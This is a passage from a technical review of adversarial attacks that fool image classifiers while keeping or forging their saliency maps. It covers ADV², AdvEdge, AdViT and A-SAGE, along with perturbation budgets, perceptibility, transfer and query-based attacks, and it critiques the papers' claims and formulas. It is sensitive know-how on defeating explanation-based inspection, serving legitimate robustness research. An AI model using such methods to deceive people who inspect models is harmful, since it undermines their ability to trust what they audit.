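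$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_x^2 + c_2}{2\sigma_x^2 + 0.0004 + c_2}$$

With the usual value of 0.0009 for $c_2$, a perfectly flat window gets an SSIM of 0.69, which is a noise rate of 0.31. In a window that crosses a strong edge and has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a noise rate of about 0.005, some sixty times lower.

An attack that moves its noise to the edges will therefore get a lower noise rate even if the total amount of noise is the same. This measure is reasonable for estimating visibility, since people overlook noise in busy areas. A lower rate doesn't show that AdvEdge succeeds with a smaller perturbation, although the papers present it that way. AdvEdge+ also changes fewer pixels, which alone should lower its noise rate. The group compares its attacks only with ADV², so the results can't separate the benefit of choosing edges from the benefit of leaving many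 pixels untouched. A random mask covering the same number of pixels would have been a useful control.

Nobody in these studies asked people whether they could see the noise. Bassett and colleagues used NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph, and found that their edge-weighted attack changed NIMA's ratings the least. But Linardos and colleagues had already found that NIMA measures such noise poorly. When they badly degraded 100 photographs with steps of 0.15, five times AdvEdge's budget, the average rating fell only from 4.26 to 3.98.

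Linardos and colleagues also noticed that the Sobel filter gives a high value to a horizon as well as to dense texture. As a result, their blurred mask let noise into the flat sky next to the horizon. AdvEdge doesn't blur its weights, so it should suffer less from this, but noise can still be conspicuous in a pixel right next to a clean line.

### Warping, C&W and the remaining failures

The group also combined its masks with C&W, which adds the size of the perturbation to the loss instead of fixing a budget, and with StAdv, the warping attack. The edge weights multiply the whole perturbation in C&W and each pixel's displacement in StAdv.

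With C&W, the masks again lowered the noise rate but did little to improve the maps. On ResNet-50, the CAM distance was 0.328 for ADV², 0.307 for AdvEdge and 0.329 for AdvEdge+. All three are worse than the 0.244 for ADV² images built against Grad. Abdukhamidov and colleagues kept the settings they used for PGD, which may not suit C&W.

With StAdv, the masks increased the noise rate, most of all for MASK. This is probably because warping barely changes flat areas, where neighbouring pixels look alike, so the mask has little noise to remove. The mask also stops some pixels from moving while their neighbours move, which can distort the image more than a smooth shift of the whole area would.

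The edge masks improved the CAM maps most with StAdv, even though they also made the images noisier there. On ResNet-50, the CAM distance fell 19%, from 0.141 with ADV² to 0.114 with AdvEdge, and on DenseNet-169 it fell from 0.172 to 0.151. The edge masks also slightly lowered the success rate in this setting. With MASK on ResNet-50, it went from 0.99 for ADV² to 0.96 for AdvEdge and 0.95 for AdvEdge+.

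The masks add almost nothing to the running time, because the attacker computes the Sobel weights once and each step then needs only one extra multiplication per pixel. Under PGD on ResNet-50, AdvEdge+ took 30 seconds per image for Grad and 195 for MASK, within about 10% of the times for ADV². The time fell substantially only for StAdv with MASK on ResNet-50, from 988 to about 731 seconds. The same combination became slightly slower on DenseNet-169, so the speedup is probably not general.

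Like ADV², both attacks fail on images with scattered benign maps and on images close to a class boundary. In the group's examples, the scattered maps come from Grad, MASK and RTS, and the one where the highlighted area moves to another object comes from CAM. Images with few edges should also be difficult for AdvEdge+, since in a photograph of a smooth vase against a plain wall, it could perturb little more than the outline.

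## How the perturbation budget limits the attack

The main PGD tests of ADV², AdvEdge and AdvEdge+ all used a perturbation budget of 0.031. The attacker has to change the prediction and control the saliency map within this budget, so its size limits how much the attacker can control the map while still changing the prediction.

### What a budget of 0.031 allows

On the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file, 0.031 is 7.9 levels, so many papers write the budget as 8/255. A value of 128 can change to anything between about 120 and 136. A value of 250 can drop to 242 but rise only to 255, the maximum.

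The attacker may move each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image independently. If a value can move up or down by at most 7 whole levels, it has 15 possible settings, so a photograph without very dark or very bright areas has $15^{150{,}528}$ variants within the budget, a number with about 177,000 digits. If every value moves by 0.031, the changes add up to about 4,666, as much as turning 1,555 pixels from black to white.

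*VoteAlign* (2026), which tests detectors of adversarial images on a CLIP classifier, uses a smaller budget of 3/255. An attack that succeeds at 8/255 may fail at this budget.

### Four measures of size

The budget limits the largest change to any single value. Other attacks limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the number of pixels it changes. With $\delta_i$ for the change to value $i$, the first two measures are

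$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

For the warping version of ADV², the measure is the smoothness loss $\ell_{\mathrm{flow}}$, which Zhang and colleagues define as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{flow}} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$ is the displacement of pixel $p$, and $\mathcal{N}(p)$ is the set of its neighbours.

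The measures can disagree completely about which change is larger:

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Largest change | Euclidean size | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.031 | 0.031 | 12.0 | 50,176 |
| All values in a tenth of the pixels move by 0.031 | 0.031 | 3.8 | about 5,018 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| A 64 by 64 square turns from black to white | 1 | 110.9 | 4,096 |
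| A checkerboard of single pixels shifts sideways by one pixel | 1 | 388 | 50,176 |

The first figure for Euclidean size is $0.031 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.0$. Restricting the attack to a tenth of the pixels gives $0.031 \times \sqrt{15{,}053} \approx 3.8$, about a third as large, because Euclidean size grows with the square root of the number of values changed. Shifting the checkerboard produces a very large perturbation by every measure in the table, but its warping loss is zero because all the pixels move together.

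A Euclidean limit of 12.0 would allow every change in the first row, but it would also let the attacker turn 48 pixels from black to white, which the 0.031 budget does not allow.

### Adding a second goal

Let $F_\varepsilon$ be the set of images within the budget that the classifier assigns to the target class $c_t$. A joint attack needs an image from a smaller set:

$$M_\varepsilon = \{x \in F_\varepsilon : \|g(x; f) - m_t\|_1 \le \theta\}$$

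where $\theta$ is the largest distance from the target map that the attacker will accept. Every image in $M_\varepsilon$ is also in $F_\varepsilon$, so the second goal can only remove options. If no image within the budget produces the target class, a joint attack is impossible too. The smallest budget at which a joint attack can succeed is therefore at least as large as the smallest budget for changing the prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the search space of ADV² as "no larger than" that of PGD. Confining the perturbation to edges removes still more images.

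Raising the perturbation budget gives the attack more images to choose from. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect search at the larger budget would always find a saliency map at least as good for the attacker.

A joint attack can sometimes beat an ordinary one because real searches are imperfect. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked a network trained specifically to give better Grad-CAM maps. Their hidden patches produced the target class on 94.70% of images, compared with 94.34% for ordinary patches. Every successful hidden patch would also count as a successful ordinary patch, so the ordinary search must have missed some solutions. The differences were larger when one patch had to work on many photographs. Hiding the patch raised the success rate for "bus" from 92.6% to 99.9% but lowered it for "cow" from 100% to 34.3%.

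An attack can control the saliency map with little extra difficulty if its budget is far larger than it needs to fool the classifier. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked networks that recognise 200 species of bird in images of 224 by 224 pixels. At a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15% for a ResNet-50 with no defence and from 76.9% to 0.05% for a DenseNet-121. A budget of 8/255 therefore leaves a lot of slack, which is probably a large part of the reason ADV² could control the map and still change nearly every prediction. However, ADV² aimed for a randomly chosen class, which usually takes a larger change than reaching any wrong class.

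The same budget limits an attack more on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 values, an undefended ResNet-18 still classified 39% of images correctly at a budget of 1/255 and 6% at 2/255. The tasks and networks differ, but we would expect this if attacks work by adding up many small effects.

### The cost of leaving pixels out

A first-order approximation gives a rough price for restricting the attack to certain pixels. Let $S$ be the target class's score minus the true class's score, and let $g_i$ be the derivative of $S$ with respect to value $i$. For a small perturbation,

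$$S(x + \delta) - S(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term is largest when the attacker moves the value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$. The largest possible change in $S$ is then

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

If the attacker may change only the values in a set $E$, such as those on edges, the sum runs over that set alone. Let $s$ be the share of the full sum that $E$ holds:

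$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

The restricted attack can change $S$ by only $s$ times as much as the unrestricted attack. To match it, the restricted attack needs a budget of $\varepsilon / s$. If edges hold 40% of the sum, then $s = 0.4$ and the attacker needs $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times the budget. A budget of 0.031 would have to increase to 0.078, or about 20 brightness levels.

An attack restricted to edges may still fit within the original budget. Suppose the target class trails by 5 points and the gradients add up to 1,000. An unrestricted attack then needs a budget of 0.005, and an attack on edges needs 0.0125, or about three levels. Both are well below the original 0.031. The edge masks' perfect success rates under PGD are consistent with this, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues don't report $s$ for their masks.

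Whether the restricted attack is larger than the unrestricted one depends on the measure. Suppose the edges cover 10% of the image and hold 40% of the sum ($s = 0.4$). To match the effect of an unrestricted attack with the full 0.031 budget, the restricted attack's largest change must be 2.5 times as large. But its Euclidean size is $2.5 \times 3.8 = 9.5$, which is smaller than the unrestricted attack's 12.0. In general, for the same effect, restricting the attack reduces its Euclidean size whenever $s$ is greater than the square root of the share of values the attack may change.

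The share $s$ depends on how concentrated the gradients are. For a training method that keeps perturbations away from important parts of the image, Redgrave and Czajka select the fewest colour values that together hold at least half of the gradient sum. An attacker confined to the remaining values would have an $s$ of at most one half and need at least double the budget. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), training a classifier on attacks with a maximum-change budget acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, which favours concentrating them in few places. An edge mask that misses those places would then have a very low $s$.

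Preserving the saliency map can also weaken the attack. In the earlier linear classifier $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, an unrestricted attacker can raise $z$ by $3\varepsilon$ by brightening the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and darkening the second by $\varepsilon$. If the map depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, these changes cancel, so preserving the map doesn't weaken the attack. If the map depends only on $x_1 - x_2$, both pixels must change by the same amount in the same direction to preserve it. The attacker can then raise $z$ by only $2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon$, and needs three times the budget to match the unrestricted attack.

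For a real network, the gradients at the original image can only estimate how large a perturbation the attack needs, because the gradients change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates them at every step and can find perturbations that the first gradient would not have led to.

### What people can see

People can often see a perturbation of 8/255, even though the norm is meant to serve as a proxy for visibility. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each of them five versions of ten bird photographs, one clean and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They correctly identified more than 80% of the 8/255 images as altered and a majority of those at 4/255, but almost always missed the changes at 1/255.

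This setup favours detection because the participants had seen examples beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw several versions of the same photograph. The attacks also targeted only the prediction, not the saliency map. Still, the images were the same size as those ADV² uses, and the perturbation budget was essentially the same, so someone who examines an ADV² image as well as its map may notice the noise.

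Norms are a poor guide partly because they ignore the pattern of the changes. Take a plain grey image with a brightness of 0.5. Raising every value by 0.031 makes the image slightly lighter, while randomly raising or lowering each value by 0.031 makes it grainy. The two changes have the same maximum and Euclidean size, and they affect the same number of pixels. But the noise rate, $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$, is about 0.002 for the lighter image and 0.52 for the grainy one.

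Norms also don't account for the image's texture. *VIP* (2025), an attack on models that answer questions about images, produced better-looking images with no fixed budget than with a maximum change of 0.2. The paper attributes this to the conspicuous noise that a fixed budget can leave in regions with little texture.

SSIM takes texture into account, but it isn't a measure of human perception either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several measures against people's judgements of when two images are just noticeably different. Neither the pixel norms nor $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ matched those judgements. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, came closest but still left a lot of variation unexplained. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a public database of people's ratings of adversarial images. Their paper, *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial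 Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also concludes that the maximum-change, Euclidean and pixel-count measures don't track human judgement. AdvEdge's low noise rates are therefore weak evidence that people would overlook its changes.

A barely visible change can have a large norm, as in the warping attacks, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about a slight rotation. Conversely, removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the norm of the change is small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that change colours or textures without a norm limit. In its test, 598 people saw pairs of images for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured image 43.3% of the time, compared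 with 50% expected from guessing.

LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, may be a better substitute. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found in a human study that LPIPS tracked visibility well across several kinds of attack, including warping and recolouring. An attacker could limit LPIPS instead of $\varepsilon$, but ADV² and the AdvEdge attacks don't.

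### A visible patch in one place

The patch attack by Subramanya and colleagues instead allows unlimited changes, but only inside a square of 64 by 64 pixels. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the patch, even when Grad-CAM doesn't highlight it.

The first-order approximation suggests why such a small area is enough. The patch contains 12,288 colour values. If the gradients point up as often as down, each value can move an average of half the brightness range, or 0.5, in the attacker's favour. These changes can total about 6,144, compared with 4,666 for changing every value in the image by 0.031. If the gradients were equally strong everywhere, the patch would have about 1.3 times the effect of the full-image change. The approximation is unreliable for changes this large, but it suggests that the patch isn't the weaker attack.

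The patch also gives a cleaner test of the explanation method. Only the patch has changed, so a map that doesn't highlight it has missed the cause of the new prediction. When faint noise covers the whole image, nobody knows which region the map should highlight, so Subramanya and colleagues say that their whole-image attacks don't necessarily prove the explanation wrong.

A saliency map can still reveal a hidden patch, because the map may be suspiciously blank there. To avoid this, the researchers rewarded the attack for saliency in the opposite top corner instead of penalising saliency on the patch. The patch then held 15.0% of the map's total saliency and the opposite corner 7.6%, both fairly close to the 8.2% that a uniform map would give. The attack reached the target class on 83.5% of images.

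Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM also partly hid it from another method, which slides a small black square over the image and records how much the class score drops. On the network trained for better maps, the share of that method's map that lay on the patch fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, though the patch still stood out.

A whole-image version of the attack, with a budget of 8/255, aimed to disturb the original class's Grad-CAM map rather than preserve it. The overlap with the original map was 0.64, compared with 0.77 for PGD, where 1 means identical. The published formula can't fully explain this result. It penalises the total of a map already scaled to sum to 1, so the penalty is constant and can't guide the search. The experiment may have used the map before scaling.

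### Joint attacks at different budgets

Few studies vary the budget of a joint attack and measure the effect on both the prediction and the map. The PGD tests of ADV² and the AdvEdge attacks, for example, used a fixed budget.

The most direct evidence comes from the joint attacks by Boopathy and colleagues that kept the map change as small as possible. On Restricted ImageNet, their reduced version of ImageNet, raising the budget from the PGD minimum to 1.6 times that level made little difference. The same was true on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for integrated gradients:

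| Explanation method and dataset | Effect on the true class's map change | Effect on the two-class map change |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, MNIST | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| CAM, CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| CAM, Restricted ImageNet | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Integrated gradients, MNIST | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These percentages follow from the slopes in the paper. The slopes don't show whether the change in the saliency map rose or fell, though a good search should make it fall. Attacking integrated gradients on Restricted ImageNet took too long, with no result after 200 hours.

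This result may not conflict with the close map matches that ADV² achieved, because ADV² had a much larger budget. In the same paper, PGD at 2/255 cut an undefended network's accuracy on Restricted ImageNet from 77% to 7%. For most images, then, the smallest budget that produces some wrong class is below 2/255, and 1.6 times that is below 3.2/255. A budget of 8/255 is more than four times the minimum for those images. A specific target class would need a larger minimum, which narrows the gap. Even so, the maps may be hard to preserve just above the minimum and much easier to preserve well above it. Running the same joint attack at budgets from the minimum up to 8/255 would test this.

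Other studies measure both outcomes but use separate attacks. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested an undefended network on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 10/255. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on clean images to 19% at 2/255 and 9% at 4/255. In a second test, an attack on the CAM map lowered the map's rank correlation with the original to 0.54 at 2/255, 0.13 at 4/255 and −0.10 at 8/255, where 1 means the same ranking of regions and 0 means no relation. Small budgets were enough to disrupt both the prediction and the map, but since the two tests used different perturbations, they don't show how often one perturbation could do both.

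Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, varied the strength and the extent of an attack on the map alone. They blend selected values from a second photograph into the original:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1 - \alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

The change is $\alpha(\bar{x}_i - x_i)$, which can't exceed $\alpha$. Their smallest $\alpha$, 0.03, therefore stays within the ADV² budget, while their largest, 0.15, allows changes almost five times that budget. They also varied the share of positively scored values they blended in, from 1% to 80%. The map changed more as either setting increased, but further increases had less effect. The attack tries to keep the prediction the same, so a joint attack might behave differently.

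The nearest recent work on both outcomes deals with cybersecurity data instead of images. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) measures how explanations shift under ordinary attacks with a maximum-change budget, but those attacks don't try to control the explanation. A related study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), summarises a classifier's accuracy over a whole range of budgets in one number, the Robustness Index:

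$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

For a joint attack, one could replace accuracy with the share of images on which the attack misses at least one of its two goals. The budgets would have to be closely spaced near zero, because a ResNet-50 in the bird experiment lost almost all its accuracy between 0 and 1/255.

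## Vision transformers, and attackers with less than full access

The joint attacks described so far mostly target convolutional networks, and they assume an attacker who knows every parameter. Some later work attacks vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that processes an image in patches, and some tests how well a joint attack works when the attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its outputs.

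### Saliency maps for a transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, or patches, and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 tokens. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, where each token takes in information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Each block has several "heads" that compute separate sets of weights in parallel. After the last block, a classification head computes the class scores. A large attention weight shows where information came from, but not whether it counted for or against the predicted class. Relevance propagation estimates this by passing the class score back through the blocks to the patches.

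Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, attacked two explanation methods for transformers. The first, Transformer Interpreter, combines attention with relevance. For each block $i$ it computes the matrix

$$\bar{A}^{(i)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(i)} \odot R^{(i)}\big)^{+}$$

Here $A^{(i)}$ holds the attention weights, $\nabla A^{(i)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to them, and $R^{(i)}$ is their relevance. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the heads, and the plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each token that skips the block unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of all the blocks gives the patches' scores.

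The second method, IA-RED², adds small trained modules to the network. Module $j$ gives patch $i$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h} \sigma\big(F_q^h(x_i) \cdot F_k^h(P_j)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the patch's token, $P_j$ is a "policy token" that belongs to the module, $F_q^h$ and $F_k^h$ are linear layers, $H$ is the number of heads and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If the score is below a threshold such as 0.5, the later blocks ignore the patch. IA-RED² therefore changes the computation that it explains. Its formula also doesn't refer to any class, so the map shows which patches the network keeps, and not which of them support "dog" over "cat". A new prediction is then less of a reason to expect a new map.

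When a transformer's saliency map has 196 scores, an attacker can adjust 768 colour values per score, compared with three for Grad, so the map should be fairly easy to control.

### AdViT: a map-preserving attack on transformers

The 2025 paper, which appeared in July, calls its attack AdViT. An ordinary attack uses only the network's final prediction. AdViT attaches the classification head to every block in turn and averages the losses, so that the perturbation disturbs the prediction at every stage. Write $P_c^{(j)}$ for the probability of class $c$ when the head follows block $j$, and $n$ for the number of blocks. The published objective is

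$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_c^{(j)}(\hat{x}) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i} w_i\,\big(g(\hat{x}; f)_i - m_i\big)^2$$

The second term is the map loss of ADV², with an optional weight $w_i$ for each patch. Abdukhamidov and colleagues suggest setting every weight to 1 at first, and they use $\lambda = 10$. The head was trained only on the last block's output, and they don't retrain it for the earlier blocks, so its predictions from those blocks may be poor.

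The first term has the wrong sign, because the paper defines $c$ as the true class and minimising $-\log P_c$ raises the probability of that class. Suppose a network with three blocks gives the true class probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average loss of 0.34. An attack that lowered them to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would raise the loss to 2.30, so an attacker minimising the printed formula would reject that image. The benign image also has a map loss of zero, so an attacker who followed the equation literally would hardly move away from it. Reversing the sign of the first term would fix the formula, as would letting $c$ stand for a wrong class, as in ADV². The stated aim is misclassification and the attack succeeded in the experiments, so the error is presumably in the write-up and not in the software.

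The tests covered nine transformers from four families (DeiT, Swin, T2T-ViT and ViT), with 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with more than 70% confidence. The perturbation budget was the familiar 0.031. With white-box access AdViT changed the prediction every time, for all nine networks and both explanation methods. The average confidence in the wrong class varied much more:

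| Classifier | PGD | ADV², Transformer Interpreter | AdViT, Transformer Interpreter | ADV², IA-RED² | AdViT, IA-RED² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| DeiT-S | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| DeiT-T | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Swin-B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Swin-L | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| T2T-ViT-7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
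| T2T-ViT-10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| ViT-L | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

At this budget, transformers did not withstand a fully informed attacker, although the paper notes that researchers generally consider them more robust than convolutional networks. AdViT's 100% success rate is a weaker result than the same rate for ADV² on ResNet-50, because AdViT could produce any wrong class, while ADV² had to produce one chosen at random.

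AdViT has the highest confidence in every row, though on DeiT-S with Transformer Interpreter it beats ADV² by only 0.02. Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe AdViT's confidence under IA-RED² as "generally around 0.60" to 0.90, but five of the nine figures are below 0.60. They conclude from the lower confidence that IA-RED² is the more robust method. That is plausible, but IA-RED² removes patches from the computation, which may also make the classifier itself harder to fool.

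The paper reports rounded IoU scores for the maps. AdViT scored above 0.8 on all nine networks with both explanation methods, so its maps closely match the originals. The other attacks, including ADV², scored clearly lower, but the comparison with ADV² is harder to judge. The best weight for ADV²'s map loss differed by a factor of about 30 between Grad and CAM, so a weight not tuned for a new kind of network could easily make its maps match poorly.

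An attack that targets only the saliency map also suggests that transformers have no special protection. This attack, by Pesce and colleagues, blends parts of a second photograph into the image. It worked better on the transformer ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-18, and it changed the transformer's confidence less.

### A-SAGE: forging a new map

AdViT is meant to keep the benign map, while A-SAGE, the attack in Zheng, Li and Liu's *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026), is meant to replace it. They use the term "explanation whitewashing" for the danger that a wrong prediction comes with a map that seems to justify it. A-SAGE adds two terms to a classification loss.

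The first term spreads the attention out. Each row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, so one can treat it as a probability distribution and measure its entropy:

$$H(a_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij} \log_2 A_{ij}$$

The entropy is 2 bits if a token divides its attention equally among 4 patches, and 7.6 bits if it attends equally to all 196. A-SAGE raises the average entropy over all layers, heads and tokens so that the network concentrates less on the informative patches.

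The second term changes the saliency map, which comes from AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers. Zheng and colleagues take the patches with the highest scores in the benign image's map as the key patches, and treat the rest as background. With $R(p)$ for the relevance of patch $p$ in the attacked image, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{lrp}} = \underset{p \in \mathrm{key}}{\mathrm{mean}}\, R(p) \; - \; \underset{p \in \mathrm{background}}{\mathrm{mean}} R(p)$$

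If the key patches average 0.8 and the background 0.1, the loss is 0.7. Swapping the two averages lowers it to −0.7. The full objective adds the terms together, with weights from a sensitivity analysis:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{class}} + 0.4\,L_{\mathrm{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\mathrm{lrp}}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is the negative of the average entropy. The classification loss reduces the true class's score, its probability, and its lead over the strongest wrong class. These signs are all correct for an attack.

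A-SAGE's map loss rewards relevance anywhere in the background, whether or not it falls on something that resembles the new label. The published algorithm also computes the map for the true class throughout, while an inspector would normally see the map for the class that the network now predicts. The objective therefore has no term for making the map fit the wrong class, and if A-SAGE produces a convincing rationale for the wrong answer, that is a side effect.

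To test whether the new map differs from the old one, Zheng and colleagues compute the cosine similarity

$$\cos(m, m') = \frac{m \cdot m'}{\|m\|_2\,\|m'\|_2}$$

which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. The scores clustered around zero on all the white-box models tested. This shows that the map changed a great deal. It doesn't show that the new map is plausible, because a random scramble of positive and negative scores would also have a similarity of about zero.

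The evidence that the maps look plausible consists of example pictures. In one, the attack uses ViT-B to alter a photograph of an espresso. ViT-B then predicts eggnog and its map moves to the white froth, which looks like a reason for that label. ConViT-B predicts face powder, and its map highlights the smooth round surface of the coffee. But on a third network, DeiT-Dis, the map spreads from the cup into the background, which doesn't support any particular label. People can easily explain a highlighted region once they know the label, and the paper reports no test in which independent viewers judged the maps.

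ADV² had already combined a wrong class with an arbitrary target map in 2018, although only on convolutional networks. Despite this, the paper also presents A-SAGE as the first attack designed to corrupt a prediction and forge its explanation together. Its own survey of earlier work credits DAmageNet, from 2020, with a dual-objective framework. A-SAGE adds the use of the transformer's attention and unusually good transfer to other classifiers.

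*JECA^2* (2026) describes a joint attack with more control over where the new map points. Its targets are forensic vision-language models, which examine an image for signs of tampering and explain their verdict in words. One loss pushes the verdict towards "real", and a second draws the Grad-CAM map away from the tampered region towards a decoy spot in the untouched background. A misleading map is useful here because the region it should highlight is the evidence of the forgery.

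### Transfer between classifiers

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's parameters can build the perturbation on a different network, called the source or surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255, twice AdViT's. The images they altered using CaiT-S, a transformer, fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time, the six other transformers between 81.5% and 92.0%, and ResNet-50 49.7%.

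The choice of source matters a great deal. The table compares A-SAGE with FDAP, an earlier attack on the prediction alone and the strongest competitor in most of these tests:

| Source | Target ViT-B, FDAP → A-SAGE | Target DeiT-B, FDAP → A-SAGE | Target ResNet-50, FDAP → A-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 16.7% → 79.4% | 54.7% → 91.2% | 40.4% → 49.7% |
| DeiT-Dis | 20.2% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 86.4% | 45.4% → 43.8% |
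| ConViT-B | 21.7% → 54.9% | 67.6% → 80.1% | 47.2% → 27.3% |
| ViT-B | (same network) | 56.8% → 46.0% | 37.1% → 21.6% |

With ViT-B as the source, A-SAGE did worse than FDAP on all eleven other networks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because ViT-B's attention is already diffuse, so the entropy term has less effect.

With DeiT-Dis as the source model, the attack's average success rate on transformers was 75.97% with the classification loss alone, 79.92% with the attention term added, 80.04% with the map term instead, and 83.01% with both. On convolutional networks, adding both terms raised the average success rate from 30.62% to 39.90%. Controlling the explanation therefore didn't weaken the attack on the prediction here, and it helped the attack transfer.

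The paper describes these as averages over black-box models, but the 83.01% includes DeiT-Dis itself, where the success rate was 100%. The other seven transformers average 80.6%. FDAP's average over the same eight transformers works out at 59.5%, so the classification loss alone accounts for more than two thirds of A-SAGE's lead, and the terms that target attention and the map contribute less.

The larger budget makes the perturbations easier to notice. People in Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiment usually noticed changes half as large, although the abstract calls these perturbations imperceptible. The paper also claims that the forged explanations transfer to other networks, but it measured the similarity of the maps only on the networks that the attacker had full access to. For the other networks, the evidence again consists of pictures.

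AdViT transferred less well, at a budget of 0.031. Its success rates ranged from 15% to 86%, with the highest between models in the same family, such as ViT-L and ViT-B. The IoU with the benign maps stayed above 0.80. So losing access to the parameters seems to weaken the attacker's ability to change the prediction more than the ability to keep the map close to the benign one.

### Adding queries

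Some attackers can also send images to the target and read the resulting probabilities. This lets them improve a perturbation that fails to transfer. AdViT's version takes five images that it has built on the source network and refines them with a genetic algorithm, a search that recombines candidates and keeps the better ones. The results for ViT-B as the target and Transformer Interpreter as the explanation method show how much this helps:

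| Source | Success by transfer alone | Success with queries | Average queries | Confidence with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 40% | 100% | 150 | 0.76 |
| DeiT-S | 42% | 90% | 155 | 0.72 |
| DeiT-T | 39% | 90% | 180 | 0.68 |
| Swin-B | 25% | 100% | 120 | 0.70 |
| Swin-L | 21% | 96% | 128 | 0.71 |
| T2T-ViT-7 | 15% | 94% | 161 | 0.69 |
| T2T-ViT-10 | 21% | 94% | 172 | 0.66 |

Without full access, the attack's success rate was 82% to 99% for 25 of the 28 combinations of source, target and explanation method, and 100% for the other three, though the abstract reports it simply as 100%. The confidence was at most 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the white-box attack, partly because the search stops as soon as the class changes and may leave the image barely across the boundary. On four transformers that companies had put online, the attack with queries succeeded 73% to 100% of the time,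 but the confidence was no higher than 0.30.

For comparison, Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran the Square attack, a random search that needs no source network and ignores the saliency map. It fooled ViT-B 87% of the time and ViT-L 89% of the time, with more than 400 queries on average and slightly higher confidence than AdViT. AdViT succeeded less often than the Square attack when it used its weaker source networks. The attacks differed clearly in their saliency maps, with an IoU of about 0.80 for AdViT and about 0.40 for the Square attack.

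AdViT's search ranks candidates by the classifier's confidence and the size of the perturbation, not by how closely their saliency maps match the original image's map. Any similarity that remains between the maps must therefore come from the starting images.

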